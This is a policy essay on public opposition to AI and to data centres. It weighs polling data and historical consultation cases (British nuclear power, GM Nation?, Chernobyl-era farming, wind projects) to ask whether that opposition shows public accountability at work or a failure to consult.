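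Threats have come from the fringe of the opposition to AI. In November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with the protest group Stop AI.

Campaign money is a poor measure of public opinion because a few donors provide so much of it. Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Anthropic, a frontier developer with its own plan for stricter AI rules, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

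### Public worries and the four tested risks

The ABC survey asked about a different set of dangers from the four that Anthropic's proposed law would require tests for (biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research).

| Possible result of AI's growth | Americans who see a "high risk" | Would the four tests address it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Yes |
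| Many jobs disappear | 65% | No |
| People can no longer make decisions without AI | 62% | No |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% | No |
| Humanity goes extinct | 33% | Partly, mainly through loss of control and biological weapons |

Public concerns overlap with the four tests more than the votes on data centres suggest, since hacking ranks first among those concerns and most people want humans to stay in control. But a model could pass all four tests and still put people out of work. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI at work, wanted protection for children. The tests would not affect electricity bills either, and Annenberg found that only 14% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on those bills.

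Addressing these worries requires other laws, in areas such as employment, child safety and electricity prices. A standards body for frontier models shouldn't try to deal with all these worries, but if it is the only new institution Congress creates, many people who told pollsters they wanted regulation won't get the kind they had in mind.

### A question pollsters have hardly asked

None of these surveys asked people how large a chance of disaster they would accept in return for AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the public how likely AI was to cause a major disaster, not what likelihood they would accept. The 68% who wanted a formal review in June did not say what result should stop a release.

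A pollster could ask about the trade-off directly. The question could describe a new model that would bring a cancer drug to patients a year sooner, and ask people the highest added yearly chance of an epidemic at which they would still release it, with the options 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and none. Many would probably choose "none", which would rule out almost every capable model, including those they already use. The pollster would then need to explain this and ask again. The pollster should also vary the list of probabilities, since people may pick one from the middle.

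## Whether opposition shows accountability at work or a failure to consult

Opposition to AI could mean that the public already has a hold on the industry, or that nobody asked the public what it wanted. The answer affects how much public involvement a new body for frontier models would need. There are at least five ways to read the opposition, and each makes a prediction:

- **Accountability at work.** Opposition is how the public makes officials and companies answer for what they do, so decisions should change when people object. Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that’s uniting America*, treats the passage of a statewide moratorium in New York as a sign that the movement is winning. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls the wider fight a test of democratic accountability.
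- **Failure to consult.** People object because they heard too late or could change nothing. Opposition should be weaker where developers asked early and the answers could alter the plan. The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026) lists secret deals among the complaints against data centres, alongside water and electricity costs.
- **Lack of information.** People object because they misunderstand the technology, so opposition should fall as they learn more. Many scientists explained resistance to nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food this way.
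- **Displaced worry.** People are anxious about something large and vague, and they object to whatever part of it they can see. Amodei regards hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. Fixing the local problems should then make little difference.
- **Considered rejection.** People understand the proposal and don't want it, so their opposition should survive good consultation. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) comes closest to this view. It argues that a town short of water and a worker afraid of automation have separate grievances, which deserve answers on their merits.

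All five may be true of different people in the same town, but the predictions differ enough for past disputes to test them.

### A court ruling that fits two readings

Opposition can show both accountability at work and a failure to consult, because officials who didn't consult people before a decision may still have to answer for it afterwards. Something like this happened in Britain over nuclear power.

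In 2003 the British government promised "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to build new nuclear power stations. It held a consultation in 2006 and announced in July of that year that it supported building them. Greenpeace argued in court that the government had broken its promise, and won on 15 February 2007 (Monckton Chambers, *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid*, 2007).

According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, Mr Justice Sullivan found the consultation "very seriously flawed" because the consultation document was misleading and people had too little information and too little time. World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'* reports that important information about costs and radioactive waste came out only after the consultation ended.

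Courts do not easily find a consultation unlawful. The case summary *Greenpeace Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State* quotes Sullivan's view that hindsight nearly always shows how a consultation could have been better. A consultation is unlawful only if something went "clearly and radically wrong".

The court held ministers to account for failing to consult, but Sullivan only declared that they had acted unlawfully and did not quash the decision. The government replied that the ruling was about the process, not nuclear power, and consulted again from May to October 2007, this time stating its preliminary view and setting out its evidence. The Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform's *Meeting the Energy Challenge* (2008) reports that more than 4,000 individuals and groups took part, including nearly 1,000 members of the public at one-day workshops in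 nine towns and cities. Some environmental groups withdrew. Greenpeace's press release *Industry insiders attack government's second nuclear consultation* (2008) cites a report in which a group of experts called the second consultation rushed and undemocratic too.

In January 2008 the government again approved new nuclear power stations. It had warned that the consultation "was not a referendum", and the main decision did not change, but some of the conditions did. In response to people's concerns, the government promised more resources for the nuclear inspectorate and a law to make operators set aside enough money for decommissioning and their full share of waste costs. This modestly supports the view that opposition shows accountability at work. It can't show whether better consultation reduces opposition, because nobody measured the same people's views before and after.

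Sullivan's ruling also depended on the government's promise to consult and on a treaty that gives the public a right to take part in environmental decisions. Opponents of a decision about an AI model would usually have neither. The Commerce Department had not promised any consultation before its June order against Anthropic, and the kind of letter it used does not require any.

A vote that stops a data centre can show both accountability at work and a failure to consult. It holds somebody to account, but it may have been necessary only because nobody asked the town beforehand. Opposition that changes nothing doesn't show that accountability is working, and it isn't enough to show that the consultation was poor, since officials can listen carefully and still disagree.

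A lack of opposition is even harder to interpret. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), the political scientist John Gaventa studied an Appalachian valley where people seldom protested, even though one British-owned company held most of the land. He concluded that many had learned from past defeats to expect nothing from protest. People may also be quiet because they don't know there is anything to object to. For example, nobody has marched against the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act, but few Europeans have heard of it.

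### What people thought after learning more

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Its official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), describe it in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. Over six weeks, about 20,000 people came to more than 600 open meetings, and the organisers received 36,553 questionnaires. They also recruited 77 people who broadly resembled the population. These people met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject on their own, and met again.

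According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, just over half of those in the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances, while the 77 were less certain and preferred delay to a permanent ban. Over their two weeks, the 77 became more convinced that GM technology could bring medical benefits but also more worried about its risks, and overall their attitudes hardened.

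This is the opposite of what we would expect if opposition came from a lack of information. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) reports the same pattern in the debate as a whole, but that is weaker evidence because people who already dislike GM food may read the most about it. The 77 had not chosen the subject, so their change of mind is stronger evidence. It would be stronger still with a similar group that had not studied the subject, because the many GM stories in the newspapers that summer could also have changed people's minds.

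The open debate was a poor guide to how many people objected. In Parliament, the Conservative John Whittingdale said it had shown that 90% of the public opposed growing GM crops commercially. Ipsos' *GM Food* describes a survey taken just after the debate, in which only 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The two figures answer slightly different questions. But if self-selection explained the whole gap, opponents must have been

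(0.90 / 0.10) ÷ (0.36 / 0.64) = 16

times as likely as everyone else to take part. Rowe and colleagues also found that participants were more negative than the public. Yet the wider public was hardly reassured, since 85% in the survey thought that people did not know enough about GM food's long-term effects on health.

On 9 March 2004, the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that she opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape tested in field trials, because of the results for farmland wildlife (Hansard, 2004). She approved one GM maize in principle, with two conditions. Whittingdale asked what the point of the public debate had been. Beckett replied that the advisers who proposed it had wanted to explore people's concerns and had never meant it as a referendum. Another MP, Andrew George, complained that Parliament could debate the decision only after she had made it.

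Three weeks later Bayer, the only company with permission to grow GM maize in Britain, gave up its plans. According to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004), Bayer said the government's constraints had made the crop uneconomic. The opponents got roughly what they wanted, but this is weak evidence that the debate worked. Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's influence on policy minor. Opposition shows accountability at work only if decisions change *because* people object, and here the field trials and Bayer's finances may explain most of the outcome.

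### What the experts didn't know

Rowe and colleagues call the belief that disagreement comes simply from ignorance the "deficit model". Its best-known critic is the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Rain had carried radioactive caesium onto their hills. In June the government banned the sale of affected sheep and said the ban would last about three weeks, but it stayed in force on some farms until 2012.

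The scientists had relied on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants take up little of it. In the acid, peaty soil of the Cumbrian hills, caesium stays available to plants, so the sheep kept eating it. The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew about how sheep graze on open hills, and designed experiments that the farmers could see would not work. In *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne argued that the farmers had reasonable grounds to doubt whether the scientists deserved to be believed, and that their distrust was not a failure to understand science.

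People who distrust an AI developer's safety tests may know nothing about virology and still have good reasons. They can see that the developer profits from the release, and that AI companies have made confident predictions before. Teaching them more about how language models work would not answer either objection. The British government similarly conceded in its 2008 nuclear paper that people's concerns did not come from a lack of knowledge.

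Wynne's argument is compatible with cases where opposition rests largely on a false belief and correcting that belief helps. Opposition to the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in England was one such case. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. The share of English children who had the vaccine by the age of two fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Further research found no link, the journal retracted the paper, and vaccination recovered.

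Learning more seems to reduce people's opposition when their fears are mistaken, and to increase it when the evidence has real gaps. Both are probably true of AI. Members of the Swiss assembly and of Meta's 2023 forum became more positive about AI over a few days, but they mostly discussed everyday uses. A panel that spent the same time on jailbreaks and biological weapons might well become more worried.

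### Whether asking early reduces opposition

The best evidence that opposition reflects a failure to consult comes from wind power. In *Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects*, Firestone, Hoen and colleagues analysed 1,705 responses from people who lived within 8 kilometres of more than 600 American wind projects. People were more likely to think the planning process was fair if the developer had been open, if the community could influence the outcome, and if they had a say themselves. The developer's openness had the largest effect. Openness and community influence were also associated with a better opinion of the project, even after the researchers accounted for the turbines' noise and effect on the landscape.

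Two problems make this finding harder to apply to AI. The survey relied on people's memories, and someone who has grown fond of the turbines may remember the developer as more honest than someone who hates them does. It also covered only existing wind farms, so it left out the places where opposition was most effective because it stopped the project.

*The Resilient Effect of Process on Perceived Fairness and Legitimacy* addresses the first problem with two experiments that randomly varied whether people knew the outcome before they judged the process. People thought the process less fair and less legitimate when public input was limited, and when the state made the decision instead of local government. People who did not yet know the outcome could not have based their judgment of the process on it. But the participants were assessing a hypothetical procedure, and someone can think a procedure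 unfair without opposing the wind farm.

Berkeley Lab (2022) divides a fair process for wind projects into access to information, participation and fair decision-making. Data-centre developers have often failed to provide access to information. They prefer to keep their plans secret so that landowners don't raise prices and rivals don't find out, and they ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Three American disputes show different versions of the problem.

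In Tucson, Arizona, county officials signed such agreements about a large development called Project Blue. The county approved the sale of the land in June 2025. Residents learned only in July, from a local news site, that the intended user was Amazon Web Services, although a county memo had named it in 2023. Annexation by the city would have given the site city water, but the city council voted unanimously against it in August. The developer continued the project outside the city and switched to a design cooled mainly by air.

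In Prince William County, Virginia, the fight was over as many as 37 data centres next to a Civil War battlefield. The chair of the county board supported them and lost her party's primary in June 2023 to an opponent of the project. The outgoing board still approved the project that December, after a meeting of about 27 hours. In August 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county had not given proper public notice of the hearing. Much as in the British nuclear case, people used a court to hold officials to account for a failure at the consultation stage.

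Lancaster, Pennsylvania, instead negotiated with the developers of data centres at two former printing plants, and in late 2025 they reached an agreement on matters such as water, noise and payments to the community. Some residents still objected. Existing zoning rules allowed data centres on the sites, so residents could influence the terms but not whether the projects went ahead. The consultation reading predicts less opposition only where people can change the plan, so Lancaster is only a partial test of it.

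All three cases fit the view that secrecy and late notice make opposition worse, but three cases chosen because they made the news can't establish it. A data centre that a town accepts without opposition gets little coverage. Confidentiality agreements are also common. The sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found them in 25 of 31 Virginia localities that had or were considering data centres. If about 80% of all projects involve such an agreement, about 80% of disputes will too, even if secrecy has no effect. A proper study would compare how often disputes arise with and without secrecy among projects of similar size.

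Surveys suggest that many people would accept a data centre on the right terms. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), which studies discussions on Reddit, describes public opinion as "conditional acceptance" and notes that public hearings often come late. It cites a 2025 survey by Airedale by Modine, which sells cooling equipment for data centres, in which 45% of people expected data centres to be good for their community and 19% expected harm. By May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre nearby. Opinion may have worsened, or the questions may have differed. Either way, not everyone who objects has weighed up a data centre and rejected it.

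### Resistance as a signal

Even if opponents are wrong about the remedy, they may have noticed a real problem. In *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), the social psychologist Martin Bauer compared resistance with pain, which draws attention to a part of the body, shows that something is wrong there, and makes people change what they are doing. A designer who treats resistance only as an obstacle loses information about what is wrong.

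Some AI companies have responded to the opposition. The developer in Tucson changed its cooling system, and Amodei says that AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices that data centres cause, which Anthropic has pledged to do. These responses also slightly support the view that opposition shows accountability at work, though a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge.

Amodei, however, suggests that opposition to data centres may be displaced anxiety about jobs and inequality. This reading is convenient for him, since his company needs a lot of data centres, but he does not use it to dismiss the opposition. He wants a direct debate about those issues, and expects the anxieties to keep coming out indirectly without one.

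The evidence suggests that complaints about data centres are at most partly an expression of anxiety about AI. The Prince William dispute began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so people can dislike data centres without being anxious about AI. Promises to deal with the local problems also weaken support for statewide bans, which should not happen if AI is the only real concern. Bapna argues more plausibly in *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet* that the backlash reflects both frustration with how companies build data centres and distrust of the AI they power.

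A survey could separate the two. It would describe the same building to everyone, with the same noise, water use and electricity bills, but tell half of them that it will train AI models and the other half that it will store hospital records and family photographs. Then

opposition due to AI = opposition to the AI building − opposition to the storage building.

If 70% opposed the first building and 55% opposed the second, about 15 points of the opposition would be due to AI itself, though some of that might be a reasonable judgement about which building is more useful.

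Opposition can also be a false or exaggerated signal. "GM Nation?" shows how far a motivated minority can outnumber everyone else at public meetings. Rivals may also fund opposition. Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, accepted about $26 million from people and companies connected with Chesapeake Energy, which sold natural gas, for its campaign against coal. The commentary *Artificial Debates* predicts that some opportunistic political force will turn the spontaneous backlash against AI into a professional and fairly radical movement.

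These are good reasons to check how many people share a complaint and whether it is true, but not to ignore it. Coal smoke was harmful whoever paid for the campaign, and an organised movement can represent people who have no time to attend meetings. Officials can also make the opposite mistake. Jacobin says US intelligence documents exaggerate the threat of "anti-tech" extremism against data centres, and warns that governments could use the label to silence ordinary critics. A random survey is a good check on both errors, because neither campaigners nor officials choose who answers it.

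### What the data-centre votes mean for models

Because the votes on data centres were about where to put buildings, it is hard to work backwards from them to what people think about testing models or stopping releases. Suppose that a fifth of voters worry mainly about what AI models can do, and 90% of them vote against a data centre. Suppose that three-quarters of the other voters also vote against it, because of bills, noise or water. The total against is

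0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 78%,

close to the actual result in November. The share of those "no" votes that came from people worried about models is 0.18 / 0.78, or about 23%. So learning that somebody voted "no" would raise the chance that they worry mainly about models only from 20% to 23%. A landslide against data centres is compatible with strong public demand for deployment blocks, and also with hardly any.

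The votes are harder to dismiss because people have no better way to object to the models themselves. Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), by the law professor Aziz Huq, argues that the federal action people need is blocked for now, while states and localities still have options. Somebody who is afraid of frontier models can't vote on their release, but may be able to vote on a data centre. Doing so is a sensible use of the only power available, and need not mean the voter is confused about where the danger lies.

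*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) helps to explain why data centres attract so much of the opposition. It argues that the public can contest decisions about AI only if people can organise, power is divided between separate bodies, and independent information is available. Neighbours of a planned data centre usually have the first two, because they live close together and the developer needs permission from a council they elect. Once the plans are public, they can also hire their own engineer to check the water figures. By contrast, the people a model might harm live all over the world, the developer usually decides alone whether to release it, and most of the evidence about its dangers comes from the developer's own tests.

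AI companies' own consultations have not filled this gap. Cohen and Suzor describe them as usually narrow and quick, with the company deciding which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. They think contestation complements consultation, because powerful people have more reason to listen beforehand if their decisions can be challenged. The first two readings of the opposition are compatible for the same reason, since a standards body or agency that knows people can challenge its thresholds has a reason to consult them early.

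"Early" here means that the public gets involved as soon as value judgements become important, which is one of the criteria Rowe and colleagues used to judge "GM Nation?". For a frontier model, that is when somebody decides which harms to test for and how to weigh them against the benefits, long before there are any test results. A public hearing held ten days before a launch would come too late, as many data-centre hearings have.

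Letting residents help set the rules for testing and blocking models would also help show why people oppose data centres. If a state did this and opposition then fell compared with similar states, many opponents had probably been objecting to data centres because they had no other way to influence AI. If opposition stayed the same, their stated concerns about water and electricity bills were probably their real reasons.
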